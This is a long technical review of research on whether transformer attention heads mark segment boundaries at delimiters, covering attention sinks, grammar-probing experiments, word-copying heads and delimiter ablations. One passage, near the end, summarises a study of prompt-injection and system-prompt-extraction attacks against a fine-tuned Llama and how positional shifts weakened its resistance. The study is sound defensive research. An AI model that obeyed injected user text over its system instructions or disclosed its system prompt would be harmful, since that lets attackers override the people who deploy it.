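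The argument applies equally to networks without attention heads, such as Elman's. Goriely and Buttery describe work by Hahn and Baroni (2019), who found units that tracked word boundaries in recurrent networks trained on unspaced text. In a transformer, at least one head has to be involved when a boundary mark depends on earlier tokens, but it doesn't have to put most of its weight on delimiters. In the alternative to catch, tag and release, for example, the head spreads its weight evenly. Attention weights can also be a poor guide to boundaries. Goriely and Buttery cite a study of an LSTM with attention in which the weights had limited value for segmenting words.

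The argument also doesn't explain why more than half of a layer's heads would find boundaries. In the example with two-symbol segments, one head that supplied the boundary would reduce the loss by the full 0.085 bits. A second head that supplied the same boundary would not reduce it further, because every later layer can read the first head's output from the residual stream. Several heads could be useful if each handled a different scale, such as sentences and whole examples, or if each gave only a rough estimate. Showing either would require evidence that the heads write different information to the residual stream.

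A boundary can also be useful without requiring attention to a distant delimiter. If a delimiter stood between the two-symbol segments, a model would only need to check whether the previous token was a delimiter. Looking further back helps only when segments are longer and vary in length, so that the model has to determine how much of the preceding text to rely on. Real text has segments like these, but a model could also recognise a new segment from its opening words or a change of topic.

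Some networks didn't learn to segment even when their design made it easy. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021) reviews work on a recurrent network that can learn when to update its higher layer, ideally at the end of each word. It recovered word boundaries in text with spaces, but one group found its segments unusable when the spaces were missing. Another group found that a similar network for translation rarely skipped updates and seemed to translate well without doing so. These networks are hard to train, so their failures may be weak evidence about transformers. But they do show that a network may not learn to segment even when segmenting would plausibly help.

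### What the rival explanations predict

Heads could attend to delimiters only because their attention weights must sum to 1, which would produce the same attention maps even if segmentation didn't improve prediction. But the first token is always available to receive that weight, so this explanation needs a further reason why heads would attend to a newline instead.

The two explanations make different predictions about experiments that change the reward for segmenting or the need for somewhere to put spare attention:

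| Change | If segmentation lowers the loss | If heads only have attention to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Train on text with delimiters at random places | Heads learn to attend to them less | Heavy attention to them can still develop |
| Train on text whose neighbouring segments are more alike | Attention to delimiters weakens | Little change |
| Train with gates that let heads add nothing | Attention to delimiters persists | Attention to delimiters falls |
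| Remove what heads read from delimiters in a trained model | Loss rises most where the previous segment is misleading | Little change, or a rise unrelated to segments |

In the last row, the location of the damage is more informative than its total size, because a network can come to depend on a side effect. In the invented example, prediction loss without the boundary rises by 0.078 bits at the first symbol of a segment and by 0.092 bits at the second, so the damage should extend beyond a segment's first token.

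Both explanations could also be true, at different stages of training. Heads might first attend to delimiters because doing so is harmless, and training might later put useful information in the value vectors they read there. The loss would then explain what the heads eventually do, but not why they began attending to delimiters. A test on the finished model would not show the difference.

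## What models trained from scratch learn about boundaries

If next-token training rewards finding boundaries, a model trained on text with hidden boundaries should learn where they are. Ordinary text is a poor test of this, because punctuation marks many boundaries and there is no agreed way to divide the text at every scale. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on artificial languages instead. The strings contained no delimiters, and the researchers knew where every unit ended.

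### Strings with hidden boundaries

The languages came from context-free grammars. A grammar of this kind generates strings by replacing a symbol with a sequence of other symbols, then replacing those in turn. Here is a small invented example:

```
text → A B    or   B A
A    → 1 2    or   3 3
B    → 1 2 1  or   2 2
```

Choosing A B, then 1 2 for A and 1 2 1 for B, gives the string 12121. The model receives only the digits. After "12", the first unit could be a complete A, or a B with one digit to come. After "1212", the first unit must be an A, so the next digit must be 1. If the string had begun "1211", the first unit would have been a B, and the next digit would have to be 2.

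Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars work the same way on a larger scale. They have seven levels, with a single root symbol at level 1 and the visible digits at level 7. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, so a string can have up to 3⁶ = 729 digits. In the hardest grammar, every level below the root has three possible symbols, each symbol above the digits has three or four rules, and the median string has 247 digits. The same short sequences recur in different roles. For example, 12 and 121 are both complete units in a grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print in full, as they are in the invented grammar.

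The main models were the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them from random weights for 100,000 steps, or about 4.9 billion symbols, using new strings throughout so that the models could not succeed by memorising. Special tokens marked the start and end of each complete string, but nothing in the training data showed the units inside a string or the symbols that had produced those units. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

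### What the trained models encode

To test whether the models had learned the hidden units, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the final layer's vectors. For each digit, one probe predicted the type of unit it belonged to at every level, such as A or B in the small example, and another predicted whether a unit ended there. The probes could combine vectors from the whole string, including later positions, because the first digit of a unit is often not enough to determine the unit's type.

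The table shows how often the first probe was right in the hardest grammar. Level 6 has the smallest units, and level 2 has the largest.

| Model | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT with relative positions | 100% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Standard GPT | 100% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| DeBERTa | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
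| Untrained GPT | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

The standard GPT has a learned vector for each position in the text. The version with relative positions instead lets attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. Allen-Zhu and Li trained DeBERTa, a modern variant of BERT, to recover hidden digits from the text on both sides.

DeBERTa did slightly better than the GPT models on small units and clearly worse on large ones. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it can recover a missing digit from the 20 or so digits around it, so its training task rarely requires the larger structure. If so, models would learn large units better from next-token prediction than from BERT's task. But DeBERTa also lacks the causal mask and trained at a different learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

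At level 5, the boundary probe was 98.8% accurate on the GPT with relative positions and 85.6% accurate on the untrained model. At level 2, the figures were 99.8% and 99.4%, but this comparison is much less informative. A string has only two or three units at that level, so a probe that always predicted "no boundary" would be right about 99% of the time.

Allen-Zhu and Li also restricted the probes to the vector at a single position, or to that vector and its two neighbours. At the end of a unit, this was enough to identify the unit's type in the GPT models, though not in DeBERTa for the larger units. The vector at a unit's last digit therefore holds a summary of the unit, as delimiters do on the summary reading, even though no delimiter is present here and the digit is an ordinary symbol that also occurs in the middle of units.

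The models learned small units before large ones. After 2,500 training steps, the probe on the standard GPT was already 99.5% accurate at level 6 but only 59.9% accurate at level 3. By the end of training, its accuracy at level 3 had reached 88.2%. Probes could also detect small units in earlier layers than large ones. A model that has to build large units from small ones would need several layers. In Cho and colleagues' prompts, a newline directly marks the end of each example, which may be why a head in layer 2 could find where examples end.

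### Subtracting the effect of distance

Attention in these models depends mainly on distance, with some heads covering a short range and others a long one. The nearest unit end is usually close by, so attention to boundaries is hard to distinguish from attention to nearby tokens in general. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore removed the part of each attention weight that distance alone would predict.

For a given head, let $\bar A_p$ be the average weight that tokens give to the token *p* places back, taken over many strings and all pairs of tokens at that distance. If token *i* gives token *j* the weight $A_{ij}$, the remainder is

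$$B_{ij}=A_{ij}-\bar A_{i-j}.$$

Suppose that a head reads from two earlier digits in one string, with these invented weights:

| Digit it reads from | Places back | Weight in this string | Average weight at this distance | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle of a unit | 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| At the end of a unit | 5 | 0.14 | 0.08 | +0.06 |

The digit in the middle of the unit would look more important on an attention map. After the subtraction, the end of the unit stands out because it gets more weight than digits at that distance usually do.

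Allen-Zhu and Li averaged the remainders in three ways. They first compared digits at the ends of units with digits one or two places to either side. The remainder was largest exactly at the end and fell off quickly around it. Next they considered the position of the reading token as well. The remainder was largest when both the reading token and the token it attended to were at the ends of units. Finally, they counted how many units lay between the two ends. Tokens at the end of a unit attended most to the nearest ends of other units, both at the same level and at different levels.

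This pattern would help a model combine units. In the small example, a B completes a text only if the unit before it was an A. The record of A is at A's last digit, so a head at the end of B has to read from that digit to combine the two. Textbook methods for parsing such strings similarly store the results for short stretches and combine them into results for longer ones. This technique is called dynamic programming, and Allen-Zhu and Li take the attention pattern as evidence that GPT models use something like it.

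The measurement is more rigorous than a single attention map because it covers many strings with known boundaries and corrects for distance, but it doesn't correct for which digit a head attends to. In the grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, only one of the ten rules that produce digits ends in a 3. A head that attended more to 1s and 2s would therefore seem to favor the ends of the smallest units. That wouldn't make it favor the nearest unit end over one further back, so a bias toward certain digits can explain only part of the result. The measurement also can't show whether the model needs this attention to predict well.

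### Models that can't attend to boundaries

Two further models help answer that. In the first, attention weights depend only on the distance between tokens and are the same for every string. In the second, each head takes a plain average over a fixed window, which covers 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 previous tokens. Neither model can give a unit end more weight than another token at the same distance. Both still learned the hardest grammar well:

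| Model | Divergence from the grammar | Unit type, level 2 | Boundaries, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT | 0.00455 | 85.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT with relative positions | 0.00043 | 93.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT with rotary positions, as in Llama | 0.00060 | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Distance-only attention | 0.00093 | 93.9% | 98.9% |
| Uniform attention | 0.00112 | 93.5% | 98.8% |

The divergence measures how far a model's next-symbol probabilities are from the grammar's true probabilities, and a perfect model would score 0. The grammar leaves about one bit of uncertainty per symbol, so all five models are close to the best possible prediction. The last two columns give the probes' accuracy.

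The cleanest comparison is between the model with relative positions and the one with distance-only attention, because the second is a restricted version of the first. The restriction roughly doubles the divergence from the grammar, so attention that responds to content helps. But the standard GPT, which can attend to boundaries, diverges four times as much as the model with uniform attention. The uniform model's wider vectors (1,024 dimensions instead of 768) may explain some of this difference.

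The probes found boundaries just as well in the restricted models. The feed-forward networks in these models can presumably recognise a finished unit from averages of recent digits and record this in the vector at the unit's last digit. Later layers can then combine these records in the same way. So a model can have accurate information about boundaries without a head that singles them out. In this setting, next-token training produces boundary-based attention where the network allows it, but models can predict well without it.

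The restricted models did worse when the symbols were ambiguous. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each digit with a word drawn at random from a set belonging to that digit. The sets could overlap, so one word might stand for several digits, much as "run" can be a noun or a verb. They measured how often each model generated a complete string that obeyed the grammar. With 90 words, overlapping sets and some words more common than others, the GPT with relative positions succeeded 92.9% of the time, distance-only attention 82.6% and uniform attention 64.4%. The underlying grammar was one of the easier ones, so the ambiguous words must have caused most of the difficulty.

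Allen-Zhu and Li also note that the restricted models perform much worse on natural text. A model of natural text has to find a name from three paragraphs ago or copy a phrase, and fixed attention weights are bad at both, so the drop was to be expected and isn't evidence for boundary attention in particular.

A model may need to attend to boundaries less in natural text than in these grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li derived a grammar of English from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences, using parts of speech in place of words. Its strings average 28 symbols, and two neighbouring parts of speech are often enough to identify the phrase they belong to. A model with only 135,000 parameters generated correct strings about 95% of the time, whereas small models failed on the hardest artificial grammar.

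### Heads that attend to the ends of words

In models of natural text, the closest parallel to attention on unit ends occurs with words split into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which may become "w", "ax" and "wing". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied how four models, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, copy such words from earlier in a text. Some heads attend to the token that should come next, while others attend to the last token of the word and seem to copy the whole word.

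To find the second kind, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts containing a run of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, then a newline and the same random tokens again. Just before the name was due to repeat, they recorded each head's output and inserted it into a prompt with a different first half. If a head carried only the next token, this should not affect the token after that. Some heads made the name's second token more likely, which suggests that they were carrying the whole name. When random tokens replaced the name, the largest such effect was at most a third as large.

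In Llama 2 7B, heads that scored higher on this test also tended to attend more to the last token of a name (correlation 0.44). This is unlikely to reflect attention that adds little to a head's output, because Feucht and colleagues weighted attention by the length of the value vector, much as Kobayashi and colleagues had done for BERT.

They then replaced the outputs of selected heads with those heads' average outputs on other text. Without the word-copying heads, Llama 2 7B got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy text exactly. Without the token-copying heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, but could still translate. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it had to repeat. The other models behaved similarly, although removing token-copying heads had less clear effects in Pythia.

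These results are strong evidence about heads that read from boundary positions, because the experiments changed what the heads contributed and measured the effect on the model's answers. They don't show that the heads segment text, since a word-copying head can retrieve a word without passing later layers any information about where that word starts or ends.

Some segmentation must have happened earlier, though, because "wing" can represent a bird only if earlier heads have brought in "w" and "ax" from the positions before it. Those heads must also have drawn more on these pieces than on those of the previous word. A head could do this if it had learned which pieces commonly occur together, even without a general marker of where words begin. The copying tests start from the finished word, so they can't show whether the model uses such a marker or learned combinations of pieces.

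Feucht and colleagues also followed heads through training. In OLMo-2 7B, some of the heads that became strongest at copying words had first scored highly at copying single tokens. This pattern was less clear in Pythia. Delimiter heads might also change function during training.

### When these behaviours appear in training

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues also tested saved versions of Pythia 6.9B from different points in training, using film reviews from SST-2. They measured text encoding by how closely the similarities between Pythia's representations of texts matched those between BGE M3's. Text encoding emerged within the first 10,000 steps and grew faster than Pythia's ability to copy the encoded information to the labels and retrieve it from them. Pythia could not classify reviews from examples until around 50,000 steps.

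If good encoding requires the model to separate the examples, segmentation should appear by about 10,000 steps too. But encoding could also improve because the model has learned more about words and sentiment. Cho and colleagues did not track attention to delimiters across these saved versions, so the timing is compatible with their proposal but does not test it. Repeating their layer 2 map at each one would at least show whether delimiter attention rises before or after encoding improves.

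More is known about when first-token sinks form. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained many small Llama 2-style models with about 60 million parameters, excluding those for the vocabulary. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. Sinks appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, and by the end of training 18.2% of heads had one. Models trained on much less data did not form sinks.

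The number of sink heads was a poor guide to how well a model predicts. When Gu and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of heads with a sink rose from 18.2% to 41.1%, while the loss on new text got slightly worse, from 3.73 to 3.80. Delimiter heads could also become more common without improving prediction, which is a reason to be careful with Cho and colleagues' argument from the large number of heads in layer 2.

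Gu and colleagues could also move the sink by changing the training data:

| Change to every training text | Where the sink formed |
|---|---|
| Random first token | First token |
| Random first and second tokens | Mostly second token |
| Same fixed token always in second place | Second token |
| Same fixed token always in third place | Third token |

A token that is always the same and always in the same place can therefore become the attention sink, even when other tokens come before it. Newlines are always the same, but they appear in different places in different texts, so these results don't carry over to them directly. Gu and colleagues left sinks on full stops and newlines to future work.

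They also gave existing models sequences of random tokens. In Llama 3 8B, 91.2% of heads still had a first-token sink, compared with 99.0% on natural text. First-token sinks evidently don't depend on the text having sentences or other units to separate. A segmenting head should be much more sensitive to the loss of those units, so random text could help distinguish segmentation from first-token sinks.

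### A network that has to place boundaries

Any boundaries a standard transformer finds are implicit in its vectors. H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, has to mark boundaries explicitly. It reads raw bytes instead of tokens. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) explains that a routing module gives each position a probability of being a boundary and then makes a yes-or-no decision, and that the main network receives a shorter sequence with one position per boundary. If two such stages each shorten the sequence by a factor of three, the main network processes about a ninth as many positions.

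H-Net learns where to put boundaries as it learns the rest of its parameters, without labelled examples. Hwang and colleagues report that it divides English text into meaningful segments, and that a version with several stages matches a token-based transformer twice its size. The advantage over token-based models was larger for Chinese, computer code and DNA, where the usual tokenization rules work less well. Mielke and colleagues described less success with earlier recurrent networks, which often failed to find usable segments.

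H-Net shows that training can find good boundaries when the architecture requires them, but it doesn't show that a model would learn them otherwise. The design sets how much the sequence is shortened, so training mainly determines where the boundaries go. Poor boundaries also hurt H-Net's predictions, because the main network has fewer positions to work with. Llama keeps a vector for every token in every layer, so its training lacks this incentive.

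### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests Cho and colleagues' assumption directly. A direct test would change how useful boundaries are in natural text, or change the training task, and then count segmenting heads. Allen-Zhu and Li used artificial strings, Feucht and colleagues studied models that others had trained, and Gu and colleagues varied the training but counted only sinks.

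Models the size of Gu and colleagues' would make such an experiment practical. Researchers could train one group of models on ordinary documents, where neighbouring paragraphs usually share a topic, and a second group on the same paragraphs in shuffled order, so that each newline between paragraphs marks a change of subject. Both groups would see the same words and the same number of newlines, but finding the boundaries would reduce the second group's loss more. Researchers could also train on the shuffled text without counting the loss on the first few tokens of each paragraph, where mistaking the old subject for the new one is likely to increase the loss most.

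Researchers would have to test for segmenting heads directly, not just count delimiter heads in the finished models, because models with distance-only attention encode boundaries without singling them out. They would also need several training runs for each condition, because first-token attention varied so widely between runs of Rizwan and colleagues' small models that a difference between two single runs could easily be chance.

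## Whether heads respond to the delimiter or to its position

A head that attends to newlines may respond to the newline token itself or to its position, such as the start of the text or a fixed distance back. Putting a different token in the same position helps distinguish the two. This test doesn't show whether a model can segment text without delimiters, or whether the same heads segment the text in every prompt. Most of the relevant experiments alter the text and measure the model's answers, so they provide little evidence about individual heads.

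### Changing the delimiters in a prompt

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their SST-2 template and measured how often the model classified the final review correctly. By default they tested 512 reviews and ran Llama 3 70B with its weights compressed to four bits. Each reported accuracy matches a whole number of reviews out of 512. With 512 reviews, an accuracy of *p* has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/512}$.

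| Change to the template | Accuracy | Correct reviews | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.60% | 469 | 1.2 |
| No newlines | 93.36% | 478 | 1.1 |
| No colons | 85.74% | 439 | 1.5 |
| No field names ("sentence", "sentiment") | 79.10% | 405 | 1.8 |
| None of these three | 50.98% | 261 | 2.2 |
| "@" instead of the colon | 91.41% | 468 | 1.2 |
| "hello" instead of the colon | 78.91% | 404 | 1.8 |
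| "positive" instead of the colon | 71.48% | 366 | 2.0 |

Removing the newlines seems to help, but only by nine reviews, or 1.8 points. That difference would have a standard error of 1.6 points if the two prompts had used separate sets of reviews. They presumably used the same reviews, which makes the comparison more precise, but Cho and colleagues give only totals, so we can't tell by how much. The results for "@" and the colon differ by one review. The other changes are too large to attribute to chance, though their ranking might differ with another template wording.

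The newline result fits poorly with a simple version of the segmentation reading, because the newline separates one example from the next. But each example still begins with "sentence:", which marks almost the same place. The table in the original lists the field names together with their colons, so the prompt that scored 79.10% seems to have contained only reviews, labels and newlines. Removing the newlines from that prompt lowered the score by another 28 points, to about chance. So the model can do without newlines when it has other markers, but apparently needs them when it has no others.

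Accuracy could fall to chance even if the model didn't confuse one review with another. Without markers, "positive" follows "film" as if it were the next word of the review, and nothing indicates that a label should follow the final review. Cho and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the two labels, so continuing the sentence doesn't lower the model's score, but the right label may be little more probable than the wrong one.

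Cho and colleagues conclude from the replacements that "the delimiter can be designed to any token", as long as it recurs in suitable places and attention heads can pick it up, though they still recommend delimiters without meaning. The result for "@" supports their conclusion. But "hello", in the same places, does 6.8 points worse than no colon, a gap of nearly three standard errors. If heads needed only a recurring token in the right place, "hello" should have done about as well as "@".

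The loss may also arise because the colon after "sentiment" is the forerunner token, where the model gives its answer. Cho and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B that this token can bias the answer directly. Its embedding stays in the residual stream up to the output, so some tokens push the model towards one label whatever the review says. The bias disappeared when they subtracted the prediction the model makes without a review. "Positive" is an obvious candidate for such a bias, and "hello" may be a weaker one. Applying the same correction to these prompts would show how much of the loss is unrelated to segments. Another option is to replace only the colon after "sentence", which leaves the forerunner token unchanged.

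### The character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested the effect of the choice of delimiter on a much larger scale. (They are not the group that surveyed attention sinks.) They separated the examples in a prompt with one of 30 characters, such as a comma, "#" or a newline, and left the examples unchanged. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's scores with its best and worst characters, on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. All the models were instruction-tuned.

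| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

The character stands between the same two examples in every version, so the large gaps in score must come from which character is used. The gaps are no smaller overall in the 70B Llama than in the 8B one. But the gap between the best and worst of 30 characters can depend on a single character. Gemma scored 65.0% on CommonsenseQA with a question mark and between 79.0% and 81.4% with the other 29, so excluding the question mark would reduce the gap from 16.4 points to 2.4.

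The test format may also contribute. Llama 3.1 8B scored at most 52.0% on MMLU, whereas Chen and colleagues had measured 65.7% for its predecessor with full attention. Su and colleagues placed the examples inside a user's chat message and say that they weren't trying to get the best scores. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on ordinary instruction data, after which its MMLU scores ranged only from 57.0% to 58.1% across the 30 characters. They don't report its range before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made the model robust.

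Part of the difficulty seems to be recognising which character is the delimiter. When Su and colleagues changed the prompt to name the delimiter, but left the characters in the same places, Qwen's average MMLU score across characters rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 52.2% to 77.8% on CommonsenseQA. The MMLU result is easier to interpret because they rewrote a description that was already in the prompt. For CommonsenseQA they seem to have added a new description, where they also told the model that questions with answers would follow.

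The choice of delimiter matters a great deal when the model can get the answer only from the examples. In Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions by topic, Su and colleagues replaced the topic names with codes such as "class_00", so the model had to learn the codes from the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy could be 20% or 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated the examples. In a dictionary task, which requires finding a key in the prompt and returning its value, the same model scored from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter.

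Tokenizers like Llama's usually merge a space with the word after it, so replacing the newlines between examples with spaces may leave no separate delimiter token and also change the token for the first word of each example. A large difference in results between the two prompts therefore shows that the separator matters, but not whether the model needs a newline in particular or just some token between the examples.

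On the dictionary task, Su and colleagues report that "attention scores" for the correct key were 25% higher with newlines than with spaces, and conclude that a good delimiter steers attention to the relevant part of the prompt. These scores come from feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and measures how much the output changes, and are not attention weights. The result therefore means that the answer depended more on the correct key, as expected of a model that gets more answers right. It doesn't identify any head that responded to the newline.

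### When place matters more than the token

At the start of a text, a token's position matters far more than its identity. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, keeping only 1,024 tokens in memory at a time. Perplexity was 5,158 when the memory held just the latest tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with newlines raised perplexity only to 5.60.

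Four ordinary words would have been a stricter replacement than newlines, which can attract attention themselves. Gu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sequences of random tokens, and most of its heads kept their first-token sink. This is strong evidence that the heads respond to the position rather than to the token there.

We can't infer from this finding, or from others about the first token, how heads treat a newline in the middle of a text. Heads that attend to such a newline must be responding to its identity, its distance from the token attending to it, or something that earlier layers have written at its position.

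Position can also outweigh delimiters when a model must distinguish two parts of a prompt. A chat model receives the developer's system instructions and the user's message as one text, with special tokens around each part. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow the system part and treat the user part only as data. They adjusted only the query and key matrices, so training could change where heads attend but could not directly change what they pass on.

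In one test, the system part told the model to check whether the user's message contained a password and to answer yes or no. The user's message was written to make the model begin its answer with a different word. The fine-tuned model resisted every time. When Wang and colleagues put general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" before the password instruction, it resisted less than half the time, although the special tokens still marked both parts correctly. In a test with another kind of attack, similar remarks lowered its resistance much less when they came after the key instruction than before it.

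The remarks add meaning as well as distance, so Wang and colleagues also tried two changes that add only distance. In one, they inserted empty tokens before the instruction. In the other, they left the text alone and raised the position numbers the model uses for the instruction. Both changes gradually made the model stop treating the instruction as an instruction. It had learned to follow whatever text was closest to the start, instead of using the delimiters to work out which part a word belonged to.

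In an earlier round of training, Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the delimiters by also training the embeddings of the special tokens, but Llama's resistance to four kinds of attack changed by only −1 to +3 points. Leaving a gap of 512 in the position numbers between the system and user parts worked better on three of the four. Resistance to attempts to extract the system text rose from 33% to 62%, though resistance to another attack fell from 90% to 85%. The gap moves the user part into a different range of positions, so the model can use position to tell the segments apart.

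These results concern what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a model could correctly locate the user's part and still obey it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's mechanisms for special role tokens are weak partly because these tokens are rare in the text used for next-token training. Newlines and colons are very common in that text. Still, the study shows that a model may not rely on the delimiters in a prompt even when they are correct.

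### Finding segments after the separators are gone

A model can track segments even when the text has no separators. In an early example, *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019), Hahn and Baroni trained recurrent networks on text without spaces and found units that tracked word boundaries. Most peaks in such a unit's activity fell at the end of a word, though it tended to signal a boundary too early when the letters so far already spelled a common word.

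Vegeto (2026), in *Right Reset*, looked for larger segments in transformers. The method considers a possible boundary after token *b* and runs the model twice on the next 24 tokens, once with all the preceding text and once with that text deleted. If the model processes these tokens in nearly the same way both times, they depend little on what came before, and *b* is a good place to cut. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors:

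$$R(b)=\frac{1}{23}\sum_{q=1}^{23}\cos\left(h_{b+1+q},\ \tilde h_{b+1+q}\right)$$

Here *h* is a token's vector in the uninterrupted run and $\tilde h$ is its vector after the deletion, both from a layer about three-quarters of the way through the network. The sum leaves out the first of the 24 tokens. Vegeto doesn't explain why, but deleting the earlier text puts this token first, where it could become an attention sink and its vector could change for reasons unrelated to any boundary. A separate program then chooses the set of cuts with the best scores, subject to limits on length.

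Vegeto made 60 test texts by joining three to six records about similar subjects, separated only by a single space. The records came from collections on finance, nutrition and science. A record counted as recovered if a single piece contained at least 90% of it and at most 10% of anything else. Using vectors from Qwen3-4B, the method recovered 47.7% of records. The best conventional method, which compared sentence embeddings on either side of each possible cut, recovered 25.9%. An instruction-trained Qwen model of the same size, asked how likely each boundary was, recovered 3.1%.

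A comparison within the same model is more useful. Vegeto also computed scores from a single uninterrupted run of Qwen3-4B, including how little attention crosses each possible boundary and how much the vectors change there. None of these scores recovered more than 19.0%. The model's processing contains considerable information about boundaries that isn't visible in an attention map from the same layer, at least not in this simple form.

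Vegeto removed the separators between records but left the full stops within them, and the program could cut at sentence ends. The model might therefore have used punctuation to narrow down the boundaries. Deleting all punctuation, or inserting the same full stops at random places, would show how much the method depends on punctuation.

A high score also doesn't mean that the model has marked a boundary. When a new record describes a different study, the model may ignore the previous record's details simply because they don't match anything it is processing, without any head marking that the previous record has ended. The external program finds the boundary by comparing two runs, and the model has no access to that comparison.

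The method's advantage disappeared on ordinary documents. Vegeto tested it on 50 Wikipedia articles with their sentences intact. Its error was 0.338, compared with 0.340 for sentence embeddings, 0.182 for a model trained on labelled sections, and 0.304 for making no cuts. Sections of one article share a subject and refer back to each other, so the text after a boundary can still depend on the text before it. The examples in an in-context learning prompt are more like the joined records, since each review makes sense alone.

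### Telling position and content apart inside a head

Cho and colleagues' own measurements include a good example of an apparent function that turned out to be a positional habit. They had found heads that attend from each label to the forerunner token before it, which seemed to copy the encoded review onto its label. But the forerunner token is also just the previous token. In an appendix to *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, they measured how much each token attends to the one before it, scaled by the number of tokens in the text so far:

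$$n_i\,A_{i,i-1}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 1. Across every head and token in four models, scores at labels did not differ significantly from scores at all other tokens. The heads copy from the previous token throughout the text, and at a label that token happens to be the one that holds the review. Replacing the labels with wrong ones also left the number of these heads almost unchanged. A comparison of this many heads could still miss a few that do prefer labels.

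Attention based on position can still be useful to the model. When Cho and colleagues cut the links from forerunner tokens to labels in every layer of Llama 3 8B, average accuracy over six datasets fell by 3.4 points, compared with 0.2 points when they cut the same number of links at random. So next-token training can produce a general attention pattern that in-context learning then relies on. Attention to delimiters could have developed in a similar way, but Cho and colleagues did not run the equivalent test on the heads in layer 2.

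There are ways to separate position from content in a head's attention scores. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each token's vector into a part *p* that depends on where the token is and a part *c* that depends on the text. If *W* combines the head's query and key matrices, the score that token *i* gives token *j* has four terms:

$$p_i^\top W p_j+p_i^\top W c_j+c_i^\top W p_j+c_i^\top W c_j$$

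A head that always attends to the previous token should get most of its score from the first term. The study applied the split to induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to the token after it. The last term determined their attention, so these heads match tokens rather than count back a fixed distance.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) does something similar for the first layer of GPT-2 Small. It approximates each attention weight as a positional factor multiplied by a content factor, divided by the sum of these products over all the tokens the head can attend to. The positional factors fall into three groups, which favour nearby tokens, decline slowly with distance, or stay about the same across the text. Suppose that the previous word has a positional factor of 3 and a newline ten places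 back has a factor of 1, while their content factors are 1 and 12. The newline gets four times as much weight as the previous word, so the head must be responding to the newline's content. If the newline's content factor were also 1, it would get a third as much weight as the previous word.

Position and content are harder to separate in later layers, because earlier layers can write information about position into a token's vector, where later heads can use it as content. For example, an induction head uses content to find the token after an earlier "warm", but it can do so only because a previous-token head, which attends by position, has already copied information about "warm" into that token's vector. Similarly, a newline's vector in layer 20 may record that it is the third newline in the prompt. A head that responds to this record would count as using content in the calculation above,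 even though the record describes the newline's place in the prompt.

A direct intervention avoids part of this problem. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines a head that attends from a closing bracket to the matching opening one. The study replaced the key at the opening bracket with one from another text that had a different type of bracket in the same position. Across 6,212 such replacements, average attention to the opening bracket's position fell from 0.183 to 0.063, a drop of 65.5%. Since the position stayed the same, the change in content must have caused the drop.

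The model in that study applies positional rotation to only 64 of the head's 256 query and key coordinates, so attention could also be calculated from each group separately. The head's highest weight fell on the matching bracket in 17.6% of cases with all coordinates, in 15.3% with the unrotated ones alone, and in 0.04% with the rotated ones alone. Llama 3 rotates every coordinate, so this calculation isn't possible there, but replacing keys would work there too. Researchers could replace the key of a newline in one of Cho and colleagues' prompts with the key of an ordinary word from the same position in another prompt. If attention from the layer 2 heads barely changed, they would be responding to the newline's position.

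### Whether the same heads segment every prompt

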